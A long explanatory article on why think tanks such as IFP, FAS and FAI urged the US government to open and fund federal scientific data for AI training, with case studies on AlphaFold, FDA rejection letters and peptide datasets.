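# Why the Institute for Progress and AI-for-science advocates want federal data opened

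## Who wants federal scientific data opened, and what they told the government

The United States government collects or pays for a large share of the country's scientific data, from satellite readings of the atmosphere to scans of the human brain. In 2024 and 2025, several policy groups in Washington urged the government to put that data into a form developers could use to train artificial intelligence (AI), and to pay for new data where too little exists. A model that predicts how a protein folds, or which alloy will withstand heat, is trained on measured examples. The groups argued that a shortage of such examples now limits how much AI can do for science in many fields.

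Four groups are the main advocates for opening federal scientific data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank with no party affiliation, works on innovation policy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit founded by atomic scientists in 1945, turns researchers' ideas into proposals for government. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-of-center think tank focused on technology and government. The Center for Data Innovation studies data and technology policy and is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The groups agreed more on the problem than on the remedy. Some wanted agencies to release data they already hold, while others wanted funding to collect new data or a way for researchers to work with records too sensitive to publish.

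### What the data is, and when a model can learn from it

Federal agencies and national laboratories collect some of this data themselves. An October 2024 paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) gives several examples, including a NASA catalog with statistics on more than 5,600 planets around other stars. SCSP is a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set up to study technological competition with China. Universities and other grantees produce the rest of the data with federal money. In the Human Connectome Project, a consortium with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) mapped the brain's neural pathways, and an NIH archive now holds the images.

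American copyright does not cover the work of federal employees, so an agency can usually publish its own measurements unless a privacy or secrecy rule forbids it. A university normally owns the data its researchers produce under a grant, but the government can use the terms of the grant to require their release. Opening federal data may therefore require a decision by one agency or a new condition on thousands of research awards. Privacy law can restrict both kinds of release. SCSP noted that health privacy rules make brain scans hard to share.

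AI-ready data is data that someone has cleaned, described and formatted so that a developer can train a model on it without much further work. Posting a file online is not enough. For example, a laboratory might post a spreadsheet with the measured strength of several hundred alloys but leave out the units and the test temperatures. A colleague could call and ask for them, but a developer merging that spreadsheet with 500 others can't do this for each one, and will either discard the numbers or train the model on numbers that aren't comparable. SCSP therefore asked that shared data come with a record of how researchers generated it, what measurement methods they used and how they structured the results. It also asked for formats that are compatible across laboratories, because a model of the living cell would need data on the cell's internal parts, its gene activity and its signals to neighboring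 cells, and no single laboratory measures all of these.

The Data Foundation, a nonprofit that works on data policy, uses the term "AI-ready data" more broadly. Its framework covers governance and technical capacity as well as quality, so an agency with clean files but no staff to maintain them would still fall short.

### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The precedent that advocates cite most is the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one structure by experiment can take months or years. Structural biologists set up the archive in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, with seven structures, and thousands of researchers added to it over the next 50 years. Journals came to require authors to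 deposit their structures, and curators checked the entries and kept them in a common format. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures. Federal agencies fund its American branch, and partners in Europe and Asia run the others.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained AlphaFold 2 on this archive. Given a protein's amino acid sequence, the program searches public genetic databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a mutation at one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines this evidence with a table of the relations between every pair of amino acids. Another part of the network turns the result into coordinates for the atoms, and the program feeds its output back through several times to refine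 it. During training, DeepMind's researchers compared the predicted coordinates with the measured ones in the PDB and adjusted the network to reduce the error.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers regard predictions that score above about 90 as comparable to experimental results. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published more than 200 million predicted structures. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the protein designer David Baker.

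DeepMind could train the model without building up decades of its own laboratory results because the whole archive was free to download, in one format, with a measured structure for each sequence. Public sequence databases supplied the evolutionary information. The contest also relied on the same community of laboratories to keep producing new structures for the teams to predict.

The PDB was public from the start, though, and it grew large because governments and foundations paid for decades of experiments and journals required authors to deposit the results. The archive's managers estimate that repeating an average structure would cost about $100,000, or $17 billion for 170,000 structures. Advocates can cite AlphaFold to argue that agencies should release old records or that they should pay for new measurements, but the PDB's history supports the second argument rather better.

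### From the Commerce Department's question to the White House's

The Commerce Department, whose agencies publish the country's weather and census data, began working on AI-ready data before the think tanks filed anything with the White House. It set up a working group on guidelines for publishing such data. In April 2024 it issued a request for information (RFI) on how it should create, curate and distribute its data. Agencies use RFIs to gather public comments before they write a policy. A workshop on AI and open government data followed in July.

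SCSP's paper, published that October, built on an essay by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who had argued that scientists work too much in isolation and should pool their experimental data. SCSP attributed this isolation mostly to incentives. A researcher who shares a valuable dataset takes on privacy, legal and intellectual-property risks and gets little credit, and funding agencies typically do not pay to maintain shared data. SCSP recommended that the Commerce Department run an inventory in which companies, universities and institutes would describe their datasets. It also wanted public-private partnerships, each focused on a specific scientific problem, to share data in priority fields.

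One of its examples was halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found by using AI to search a catalog of compounds at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts. SCSP said the discovery would have been impossible without such a catalog. That may be true, but the catalog only supplied the candidates. The team had first tested about 2,300 compounds against the bacterium *E. coli* and trained its model on the results. Halicin is better evidence for another point in the same paper, that a fairly small amount of data is often enough if it is relevant and of high quality.

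The change of president gave advocates a larger opportunity to make their case. On January 23, 2025, Donald Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, a national strategy to sustain American dominance in AI. A Federal Register notice of February 6, 2025, invited companies, universities, state and local governments and the general public to propose priority actions for the plan by March 15. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates research on computing, ran the process with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and published 10,068 responses on April 24. Later that month, NITRD issued another request for information, on the government's plan for AI research, and said that officials would also consider these responses when they rewrote that plan.

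### What the four groups filed in March 2025

FAI made the most detailed case for openness. In its main response, *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), it wrote that the government could help AI-assisted science "by expanding access to its many science-relevant datasets". It wanted federal grants to require that any dataset they funded carry either a CC-BY license, which lets anyone reuse the data with credit, or a CC0 dedication, which waives all the owner's rights. Every grant proposal would need a data-sharing plan that specified details such as the metadata format, and every funded dataset would go into one open index where AI researchers could find it. FAI also asked for national repositories that would acquire large scientific datasets under licenses "that explicitly allow reuse in AI training".

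Most of these proposals would bind grantees, who own much of the data in question. FAI suggested waiving parts of the Bayh-Dole Act, the 1980 law that lets universities own what they invent with federal money, so that data and code would be open by default. That proposal looks misdirected, because the act governs inventions, while rights in data come mainly from the grant rules. The licensing condition would probably do more to open data.

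FAI acknowledged that opening the data would cost money. It said outdated computer systems and access policies made the Energy Department's datasets hard to combine. It cited an estimate of about $100 million to prepare the department's physics and chemistry data for training large models, though it thought private partners might lower the cost. It wrote that with another $20 million to $40 million, the department could build robotic laboratories that make and test new materials around the clock.

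A day later, FAI sent a second response, mainly about copyright, in which it proposed a Bureau of Data Management inside the Commerce Department. The bureau's staff would ask industry which government datasets were most valuable and then "liberate" them, either as open data or under license to AI developers. FAI also urged trade negotiators to seek exclusive access for American firms to valuable datasets abroad, including scientific ones.

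When the Action Plan appeared in July, FAI said in *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan's call to make federal scientific datasets available for training was in line with FAI's own recommendations. The March text supports this, although readers cannot tell from it whose advice the White House followed. Clare Zhang (2025), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, also listed high-quality scientific datasets among the plan's goals.

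In *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025), the Center for Data Innovation made data one of seven priorities and proposed a National Data Foundation, which would fund datasets the way the National Science Foundation funds research. Hodan Omaar (2025), who signed the response, argued that the United States treats data "more as a regulatory challenge than a national asset".

Omaar contrasted the idea with Britain's planned National Data Library, which is meant to organize and catalog data that public bodies already hold. Omaar wrote that the United States does not have the data at all in many critical areas, and that some of what is missing belongs to private industry. The foundation would therefore pay for large machine-readable datasets in sectors such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing. It would also put public data into usable formats, support privacy tools and help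 companies, researchers and agencies pool their data.

The proposal is three paragraphs long, includes no budget, and is not chiefly about science. Elsewhere in the response, the Center asked the administration to support AI for discovery but also to prioritize AI that improves existing systems, such as hospital administration and disaster response, which it suggested might often produce benefits sooner.

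*Securing American AI Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists' response to the government, makes 22 recommendations, the third of which is to "create AI-ready collaborative datasets to accelerate progress in the life sciences". The technology news site The Stack instead covered the response's calls for stricter checks on the data that agencies buy, an early-warning system for AI threats and standards for sharing health records, in an article titled *Improve privacy standards to fuel AI adoption, US scientists tell government*.

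FAS wanted the government to fund every stage of this work, from identifying which datasets biologists need to certifying automated collection methods and hosting the results in open repositories. It thought that even a modest sum would produce something useful to researchers and start-ups, and that other sciences could copy the model. It also recommended that the Energy Department use robotic laboratories to search for new materials, with data from each round of experiments improving the models that choose the next round. Both recommendations were for creating new data.

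For sensitive records, FAS urged agencies to adopt privacy-enhancing technologies, which let analysts work with confidential data while exposing as little of it as possible, and to report on how they use them. It also proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead work on common rules for anonymizing health data, sharing it securely and giving outsiders access. This is controlled access, in which approved users work with data under set conditions, and it differs considerably from FAI's public licenses. In the 22 recommendations, FAS did not ask agencies for a general release of the scientific data they already hold.

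The Institute for Progress (IFP) later became one of the most active advocates of scientific data for AI, but opening that data was not among the six priorities in its response (Institute for Progress, 2025). Those were data centers and their power supply, open source AI, ambitious research projects on reliability and security, testing of models for national security risks, foreign talent, and export controls. IFP did propose prizes for open source models in drug discovery, materials science and other fields. It also asked for one kind of new training data, datasets that link old software to mathematical specifications and proofs, so that AI could help remove bugs from critical systems. It sounded lukewarm about open datasets in general, saying that they would help foreign developers too. IFP began making its own proposals on scientific data in June 2025.

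### How common the request was

IFP also used AI to extract recommendations from all 10,068 responses, put them in a searchable database and described the results in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals had sent about 93 percent of the responses. Most of those were very short and hostile, and around 95 percent concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. IFP set them aside and focused on 721 responses from organizations, which yielded 4,784 recommendations.

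IFP sorted the recommendations into 20 topics, with some under more than one. "Data & IP" was among the three most popular, alongside regulation and infrastructure. Its popularity doesn't necessarily show broad support for opening data, because the topic also covers intellectual property and could include both a publisher's demand for payment and a biologist's plea for open archives. IFP's analysis gives no figure for the topic, though the total must exceed 721, the count for security, which was not in the top three. The analysis also doesn't separate scientific data from the rest of the topic.

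The recommendations on narrower topics suggest that opening scientific data was a less popular cause. IFP counted 462 recommendations on basic science, just under a tenth of the total, and described five main themes: more money for fundamental AI research, computing power for scientists, interdisciplinary centers, defense funding for more reliable and secure AI, and research on how to evaluate models. Access to scientific data is not among them. The closest proposal in the analysis is for a national repository of open source models and datasets, which IFP filed under open source AI, a topic with 156 recommendations.

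## The case for releasing data the government already holds

The simplest argument for release is that taxpayers have already paid for the measurements an agency holds, and one more copy of a file costs almost nothing. In its August 2025 introduction to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals on AI for science and security, IFP blamed "a mix of poor incentives and antiquated government computer systems" for so much of this data still going unused. It wrote that many barriers are accidents of old regulation, or persist because nobody can easily make money from the data. It conceded that much of the world's data could be useless for training AI, but thought that scientific datasets on hard drives in agencies and universities could be of great value to society.

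Federal officials have an incentive to withhold data. An employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority can lose their job and go to prison, while nobody gets into trouble for not releasing a file.

The argument that the public should have access to data it paid for works best for data that agencies collect themselves, such as weather readings. It is weaker for the files that drug companies send to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the subject of IFP's most detailed proposal about records the government holds, because companies and their investors paid for most of that research.

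### What the FDA knows about failed drugs

Before a company tests a new drug in people, it sends the FDA an application with its manufacturing plans, the results of animal studies and a protocol for the first trials. The file grows as the trials proceed, and if they go well it becomes an application for approval. IFP's *Biotech's Lost Archive*, an August 2025 essay by Ruxandra Teslo, puts the typical length at 10,000 to 20,000 pages, including most of the written exchanges between the company and the FDA. The agency keeps these files for both successful and failed drugs, but outsiders see very little of what is in the files for failed drugs.

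A model trained only on approved drugs cannot learn what distinguishes them from rejected ones, and published research is a poor substitute for the missing files on rejected drugs. In a memo for IFP, *Improving FDA Transparency for Public Health*, Buck (2024) cites a study of 74 antidepressant trials. Researchers had published almost all the positive results, but most of the negative ones went unpublished or appeared with a favorable spin, so the literature overstated the drugs' effectiveness by about 32 percent. Companies' announcements leave out even more. FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the press releases that followed and found that companies had mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the head of an advocacy group that supports releasing the letters.

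IFP mainly wants to help small companies get through the approval process. Large drug companies have decades of their own filings and can train models on them. A manager at Novo Nordisk said that doing this cut the time to draft a clinical study report from 12 weeks to 10 minutes. Start-ups have no such archive and often pay consultants instead. IFP cites an analysis of 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, which attributed 30 to 55 percent of large firms' advantage in approval times to familiarity with the process. The analysis is decent evidence that experience helps, but it is old and doesn't show that reading another company's files would help as much.

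Founders told IFP that they would particularly value the section on how a company makes and tests its product, which is also the hardest part to get. The company owns this information, and the FDA only holds a copy. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and other statutes forbid officials to disclose trade secrets. Courts used to require an agency to show that disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, as the essay's appendix explains, though the main text still describes a version of it. Agencies can now generally withhold information that the company keeps private and shared with the government in confidence. They must also foresee some harm from release, but in 2022 an appeals court ruled that harm to the company's commercial interests counts.

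The essay describes a case in which this protection still applied more than 20 years after work on a drug had ended. Researchers wanted to try the abandoned HIV drug Ro 24-7429 against leukemia and asked the FDA for its file. The agency released 464 pages, including trial protocols and reports of side effects, but removed everything about manufacturing.

### Buying the files from bankrupt companies

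IFP proposes a fund, with federal or philanthropic money, that would buy files from bankrupt biotech companies. Bankruptcy judges can approve the sale of a failed company's data along with its other assets, so the FDA would not have to disclose anything. The fund's lawyers would watch for such cases and bid for non-exclusive rights. Its engineers would digitize each file, remove patients' identifying details and put the rest in a searchable library. Developers could use the library to train a model that drafts applications and predicts the FDA's objections. IFP also considers having Congress narrow the definition of a trade secret so that old files become public, but it expects this to be slow and politically uncertain, and the change would do little for newer technologies such as gene editing.

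In one recent bankruptcy, two complete files sold for $25,000 each. IFP estimates that at that price, 100 files, 20 for each of five types of drug, would cost about $2.5 million. The estimate is based on that single case and covers only the purchases, not the lawyers, the engineers or the removal of patient details. A trustee who might sell a drug to a buyer hoping to revive it would probably want much more than $25,000 from the fund, because that buyer would pay less once the drug's manufacturing methods were in a public library.

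The library would also consist mostly of files from failures, many of them companies that simply ran out of money. A hundred files hold one to two million pages, which is plenty to train a model to write applications. For predicting approval, they provide only about a hundred examples, few of them successes, so developers would need to add files on approved drugs from elsewhere. The plan is still cheap enough to try and requires no new law, but it involves buying private records, and agencies would release nothing.

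### The FDA's rejection letters

The FDA had meanwhile begun to publish some of what it knows about failures. When it decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the deficiencies. In October 2024, Buck urged Congress to require the agency to publish these letters with confidential details redacted. The FDA posted more than 200 of them in July 2025, a month before IFP's essay appeared, but they concerned drugs it had later approved, and most were already public. On September 4, it made a larger change by releasing 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. Wicks and Butler (2025) noted in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that letters of that kind had never been public. The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly.

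The letters contain only a small part of what IFP wanted. They list what the FDA found wrong but leave out the thousands of pages of data behind its findings. PharmaVoice reported that most of the 14 letters released in July 2026 concerned product quality and manufacturing facilities, the subjects start-ups want help with. It also reported that some had entire sections blacked out. There are far too few letters to train a model from scratch. A developer could more plausibly give them to an existing model and have it check a draft application for the same mistakes.

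Drug companies object even to these releases. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer, arguing that the releases were illegal and let competitors profit for free from lessons that were expensive to learn. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), the firm found that at least 36 of the 127 letters about unapproved products then in the database revealed applications that had not been public. In four letters, the firm said, the FDA had left in detailed clinical information that rivals could use. The firm's main request was modest. It asked the FDA to give companies notice and a chance to object before putting a letter online.

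A letter helps other developers by sparing them a mistake that its recipient paid to make, so the benefit the FDA advertises is hard to separate from the harm the manufacturer complains of. Buck replies that companies would gain as a group if all of them had to disclose, since each would learn from the others, and that questions of safety and efficacy are not proprietary anyway. Buck also points out that the European Medicines Agency has given access to data on rejected drugs since 2016 without systematically putting companies at a disadvantage. That evidence is limited, because the agency suspended most of its publication of trial data from 2018 to 2023. Gains to the industry also may not make up for the harm to a company with a single drug. Advance notice looks like a reasonable concession, although it would slow the releases and give companies time to sue.

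Start-ups can learn from the rejection letters the FDA has posted, but no one can count on the agency to post more. It paused the releases after the petition, confirmed the pause in July, and posted 14 new letters within days, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused*. It also planned to propose a rule in October that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. A second pause seemed to have begun by November 12, when Liu (2026) published *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. But two letters from later that month were on the agency's website by December 2, as Hobbs (2026) noted in the trade column *Watchdog Wednesday*.

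### Using data without handing it over

Publishing data is irreversible, and owners who fear losing control of their data tend to refuse. Trask and Strahm propose a solution in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, a September 2025 essay in IFP's collection. Andrew Trask leads OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The essay covers all the world's digital data, most of which is in private hands. Federal records are a small part of it.

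The paper starts from a defect in the market for data. A seller hands over a copy, which the buyer can use for any purpose or pass on, so every customer is a potential competitor. Hospitals and companies therefore keep their data to themselves. Under what the paper calls attribution-based control, an AI system would have to let data owners decide which of its predictions their data supports, and let users decide which owners' data contributes to the answers they get.

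Suppose a hospital has 20 years of medical scans. It would train its own section of a larger model inside a secure enclave, a walled-off part of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. The hospital would contribute this section and keep the scans. A doctor elsewhere could then ask the model a question and choose which hospitals' sections to consult, and each hospital would decide whether to allow that use. The software would encrypt the question, send it to the sections whose owners agreed, combine the outputs and pay each owner a royalty. If the hospital later withdrew, the others could continue without its section.

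Retrieval is a simpler method for text. The documents stay in the owner's database, and the model looks up passages as needed. If the owner cuts off access, no later answer can draw on the documents. Neither method alone stops a user from reconstructing a patient's record through repeated questions, so Trask and Strahm would also use differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to the outputs.

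Several of these parts exist. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released FlexOlmo, a language model in which data owners train separate sections and can later remove them. But the sections depend on a shared base model trained on public text, and nobody can trace that model's contribution to particular owners. The proposal describes the extra computation as comparable to that of ordinary web encryption. This is roughly fair for secure enclaves, but calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout, which the proposal also includes for combining the sections, can take thousands of times longer than normal ones.

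No one has yet assembled the whole system. The essay proposes that the government do it on the model of ARPANET, the Defense Department network that grew into the internet. A small team at DARPA, the department's agency for high-risk research, would build and test a prototype. The National Science Foundation would subsidize the first universities and laboratories to adopt it, provided they used it across the whole institution, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write common standards. The essay doesn't include a budget. For federal agencies, such a system would be most useful for records they can't publish, such as veterans' medical files, and not for weather data, which needs no such controls.

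### How much data is out there

Trask and Strahm estimate that the world has digitized 180 zettabytes (180 billion terabytes) of data and that leading models train on a few hundred terabytes. The total is 600 million times the size of a 300-terabyte training set, so the "million times" in the title looks low. It is a billion times the size of the largest training set they list, 180 terabytes for a version of Meta's Llama 4.

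The authors treat the 180 zettabytes as an accumulated stock, but the figure is probably a yearly total. IFP's introduction describes the same kind of total as data generated each year, and the number matches a forecast by the market research firm IDC of all the data that people and machines would create or copy in 2025. IDC counts a film again each time someone streams it. It estimated that only about a tenth of the 2020 total was original and that less than 2 percent was kept into the next year. If 2 percent of 180 zettabytes were kept, 3.6 zettabytes would remain, or 12 million times a 300-terabyte training set. If nine tenths of that were duplicates, the ratio would fall to about 1.2 million.

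The title's million therefore holds up after some large downward adjustments, but it is little guide to how much data is useful to science. Video makes up most internet traffic, and much of the rest consists of backups, logs and security footage. Nobody has a good estimate of the scientifically useful share. Bytes are also a poor measure of usefulness, since the protein structures used to train AlphaFold would fit on a laptop.

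The authors also warned that AI progress could stagnate without access to private data, and expected little from letting models reason for longer. Language models have since improved rapidly, partly through longer reasoning. The case for more data is now stronger in fields where a model needs measurements that reasoning can't supply.

### Privacy and the cost of release

Health records are among the most valuable of those measurements and the hardest to release safely, because patients can be identified even after their names are deleted. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's hospital record in a supposedly anonymous dataset by matching birth date, sex and ZIP code with the voter roll. In 2019 researchers at the Mayo Clinic used face-recognition software to match brain scans to photographs, and identified 70 of 84 volunteers. Releasing the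 files of bankrupt biotech companies carries the same risk, since a trial might involve only 30 patients with a rare disease.

Advocates generally respond by proposing controlled access. FAS recommended it for health data, and the White House's AI Action Plan also calls for secure settings in which researchers can use restricted federal data. Controlled access answers much of the privacy objection, but it gives up part of what made the open archives so productive, because a student or a start-up with an unexpected idea has to apply first. Adding noise also has a drawback, since it blurs the results most for small groups, such as those same patients with rare diseases.

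Cost is the other difficulty. Copying a clean file costs almost nothing, but someone has to pay to clean it first, as FAI acknowledged. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, later said that the agency had held back its rejection letters because redacting them would take too many people, not because companies objected. Buck suggested in 2024 that language models could do much of this work and proposed a pilot to measure the staff time involved. Models have since become much better at such tasks, but an official who could be prosecuted for a mistake will still want to check the result.

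Storage and downloads also cost money. In 2020 NASA's inspector general warned that the agency had not properly planned for the fees its cloud provider would charge when people downloaded its Earth observations. NASA expected its archive of those observations to reach about 247 petabytes by 2025. Storage and download bills are usually small compared with the cost of collecting the data again, but they recur every year, and an agency under pressure to save money can cut them quickly.

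### The data that went offline in 2025

An agency can also withdraw data it has already published. At the end of January 2025, federal agencies began taking down web pages and datasets to comply with President Trump's orders on gender and diversity programs. Within days, *The New York Times* counted more than 8,000 missing pages. The material removed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included results from its long-running survey of teenagers' health. FAS put a notice about the removals on one of its policy memos.

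Lawsuits brought some of the material back. On February 11 a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages that a doctors' group had sued over, including the teenage survey. In September the Department of Health and Human Services settled another lawsuit by agreeing to restore more than 100 pages and datasets. Groups outside the government preserved other material. After the Environmental Protection Agency removed EJScreen, a tool that mapped pollution alongside income and race, a coalition rebuilt it from saved copies. Harvard Law School's library copied more than 311,000 datasets from the government's main data portal.

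The rescuers could do this because the data had been open to anyone. Under controlled access, researchers often aren't allowed to take copies, so there would have been far fewer to rebuild from. But an archive preserves only the data already collected. When the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of billion-dollar disasters in May 2025, the old entries remained online. To add new ones, the nonprofit Climate Central had to hire the scientist who had run the database.

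## The case for paying for new datasets

Agencies can't release measurements that nobody has made or kept. Researchers looking for new antibiotics may test hundreds of molecules, publish the one that works, and leave the failures unpublished. IFP's *How Scientific Incentives Stalled the Fight Against Antibiotic Resistance* (2024) says these negative results are worth far more to model developers than one more success.

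IFP says the gap exists because nobody gains much by filling it. Anyone can copy a public dataset, so a company that paid for one can't recover the cost by selling it. Universities reward new findings more than shared infrastructure, and a typical grant pays for three to five years of work on a specific question. Tom Kalil, a science policy adviser, says in the Federation of American Scientists' interview *AI for science* that researchers ask what dataset they could build with $500,000 to $1 million, not which dataset would transform their field. The argument is sound for open data, but companies do pay for data they can keep secret, as the large drug companies' archives show.

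### The FAS plan for biology

In January 2025 FAS published a fuller version of the life-science proposal it sent to the White House two months later. DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly (2025), in *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects*, argued that biology need not wait another 50 years for the next Protein Data Bank. They laid out five steps:

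1. Scientists from several disciplines choose a dataset, estimate how much data a model would need and set standards for measurement and quality.
2. They develop a collection method and establish what each data point will cost.
3. Automated laboratories adopt the method and pass a certification.
4. Researchers at universities and companies ask those laboratories to run their samples at a subsidized price.
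5. The results go into a permanent public database.

Suppose biologists want to predict how mutations change an enzyme. They would first agree on the temperature, chemical conditions and units. A university group could then send its variants to a certified laboratory, which would measure all of them, including the ones that don't work. The results would go to the group and eventually to the database. Several laboratories would collect data to the same standards, so the project could continue if it lost one.

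An agency modeled on DARPA would award grants of $1 million to $5 million for the first two steps and $10 million to $50 million for collection. The memo doesn't give a total budget, but five planning grants and two collection grants would cost between $25 million and $125 million. Separately, the White House budget office would tell the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIH to plan grants that pay out in installments as researchers deposit data. Kalil had complained that agencies don't enforce the data-management plans they already require. Withholding the next payment until researchers deposit their data would probably work better than requiring another plan.

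Researchers could also ask for an embargo. In protein engineering, the sequence is the patentable product, so releasing it immediately could prevent its inventor from patenting it. DeBenedictis and colleagues thought one to two years would be enough. The embargo would start when the data were collected, so results never published in a journal would also be released.

The staged grants are the best part of this design, because a funder could learn whether a dataset is practical for at most $5 million before committing ten times as much. The memo also recommends that nonprofit research organizations run the projects, and it cites the Open Datasets Initiative at Align, where DeBenedictis works, as a model. DeBenedictis therefore has relevant experience and an interest in the funding.

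### A million peptides

IFP proposed a dataset of antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, usually fewer than 50, that animals and other organisms make to kill microbes. Many are attracted to a bacterium's negatively charged membrane and punch holes in it. IFP is too optimistic in arguing that bacteria can't easily evolve resistance because they would have to change the charge of their whole surface. Some bacteria resist colistin, a peptide antibiotic of last resort, by making their outer membrane less negative.

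The existing datasets are small and uneven. One carefully curated database, APD3, has just under 4,000 sequences, most of them from frogs and other amphibians. It includes only peptides with demonstrated activity, so it leaves out the failures needed to train a model. Another, CAMPR4, has about 20,000 sequences, but around half are predicted or synthetic and may never have been tested. The databases also use different formats.

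IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (June 2025), its response to the request for information on the national AI research plan, asked for $350 million over five years to build a database of a million peptides. IFP's *A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance* (August 2025) proposed that an NIH institute first merge and standardize the existing databases, in under a year and for perhaps less than $5 million. The institute would then pay universities and national laboratories to make and test new peptides, including ones that turn out to be useless.

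The budget comes to $350 per peptide. Commercial suppliers charge $5 to $10 per amino acid, so a typical peptide of 20 amino acids costs up to $200 to make, which leaves at least $150 for testing. On IFP's schedule, an automated setup makes and tests 8,000 peptides every two weeks, or 208,000 a year. One setup would need nearly five years to reach a million, and ten would need about six months.

The budget uses retail prices, but the schedule relies on SPOT synthesis, in which a machine builds peptides on a sheet of cellulose for less than 1 percent of the retail cost. A million peptides would then cost less than $2 million to make, and almost all the remaining expense would be testing. IFP calls $350 million an upper bound and expects the real cost to be far lower.

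Testing is also the least certain part of the schedule. IFP says one researcher can probably test 400 peptides in a week, but it allows about the same time for 8,000. If a laboratory tried each peptide at eight concentrations on ten kinds of bacteria and one kind of human cell, it would need 88 measurements per peptide, or about 700,000 for each batch of 8,000. Robots can make that many measurements, but a single pipetting machine probably couldn't.

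IFP's June response also promised a 1,000-fold increase over existing resources, which is inconsistent with its statement that researchers have "only a few thousand" validated sequences. A million sequences would be a 250-fold increase over 4,000. Adding the half of CAMPR4 that isn't predicted or synthetic to that baseline would reduce the increase to less than 100-fold. The number of sequences may matter less than what researchers measure. IFP notes that some methods have already screened as many as 800,000 sequences at once, but such a screen usually gives a rough result for one bacterium and little information about safety in people.

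The closest precedent is the Protein Structure Initiative, on which NIH spent $764 million between 2000 and 2015. IFP's earlier essay says the initiative contributed thousands of protein structures. The August essay credits it with hundreds of thousands that became AlphaFold's essential training data, which can't be right, since the entire Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures in 2020. The initiative is good evidence that an agency can industrialize a laboratory method, but most of AlphaFold's data came from elsewhere.

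### Recording laboratory work, and the X-Labs

In *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* (IFP, 2025), Ben Reinhardt proposes capturing knowledge that scientists rarely write down. A paper on making carbon nanotubes might give the temperature and the catalyst but not mention that the reactor takes three hours to settle or that residue from the last run affects the yield. Reinhardt wants new laboratories to record nearly everything their scientists do, using body cameras, keystroke logs and other tools, and to train models on the recordings while doing serious research.

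The program would cost $2 billion over eight years. Twenty pilot laboratories would share $200 million over two years, and the best five would continue for another six. The essay lists the annual funding for each of the five as $50 million in one place and $60 million in another, but only $60 million brings the program's total to $2 billion. Companies could pay 25 to 50 percent of the costs in return for preferential access, which partly conflicts with the aim of making the data a public good.

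Reinhardt compares the recordings to the internet text that made language models possible. But billions of people wrote that text, and five laboratories would produce a tiny record by comparison. Little evidence supports the prediction that research could become 10 to 100 times as productive in some fields. The pilot phase is still a reasonable way to find out whether such recordings are useful for training models.

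Reinhardt suggests funding these laboratories through X-Labs, IFP's plan to give independent research institutions flexible grants of $10 million to $50 million a year. Some institutions would do basic research, and others would build a missing tool or dataset. IFP contrasts these grants with the R01, NIH's standard grant, which it says provides about $600,000 in total over three to five years. That figure is closer to the average for a single year. Even if an R01 provides $600,000 a year, the smallest X-Lab would get more than 15 times as much, and its leaders could move money between staff and equipment as the work changed.

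The government adopted a version of this idea. In May 2026 NSF announced up to $1.5 billion for X-Labs over ten years, starting with scientific instruments and quantum systems. That averages at most $150 million a year, enough for three to 15 laboratories of the size IFP had in mind. Zhang reported that IFP co-founder Caleb Watney had proposed 25. NSF also ties the money to milestones. The program's leaders told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that every team begins with a trial project of about nine months.

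Daniel Correa, who heads the Federation of American Scientists, defended the program in the group's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*. He wrote that it takes up only about 2 percent of NSF's research budget, and that similar laboratories with philanthropic funding had already cut the cost of measuring proteins 27-fold. The MIT economist Pierre Azoulay doubts that government money is the right way to expand the model, and some universities fear losing grants to the program.

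X-Labs may produce useful data, but NSF says they should go beyond "publications and datasets" and develop technology that private investors will back. In September, NSF added AI for physical systems and previewed a topic called From Sequence to Function, which sounds closer to what FAS wanted. NSF's dedicated data program, *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2026), offers $60 million to $100 million to improve existing scientific datasets. It rules out collecting new ones, which it leaves to NSF's individual directorates.

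### Why protein structure was a good fit

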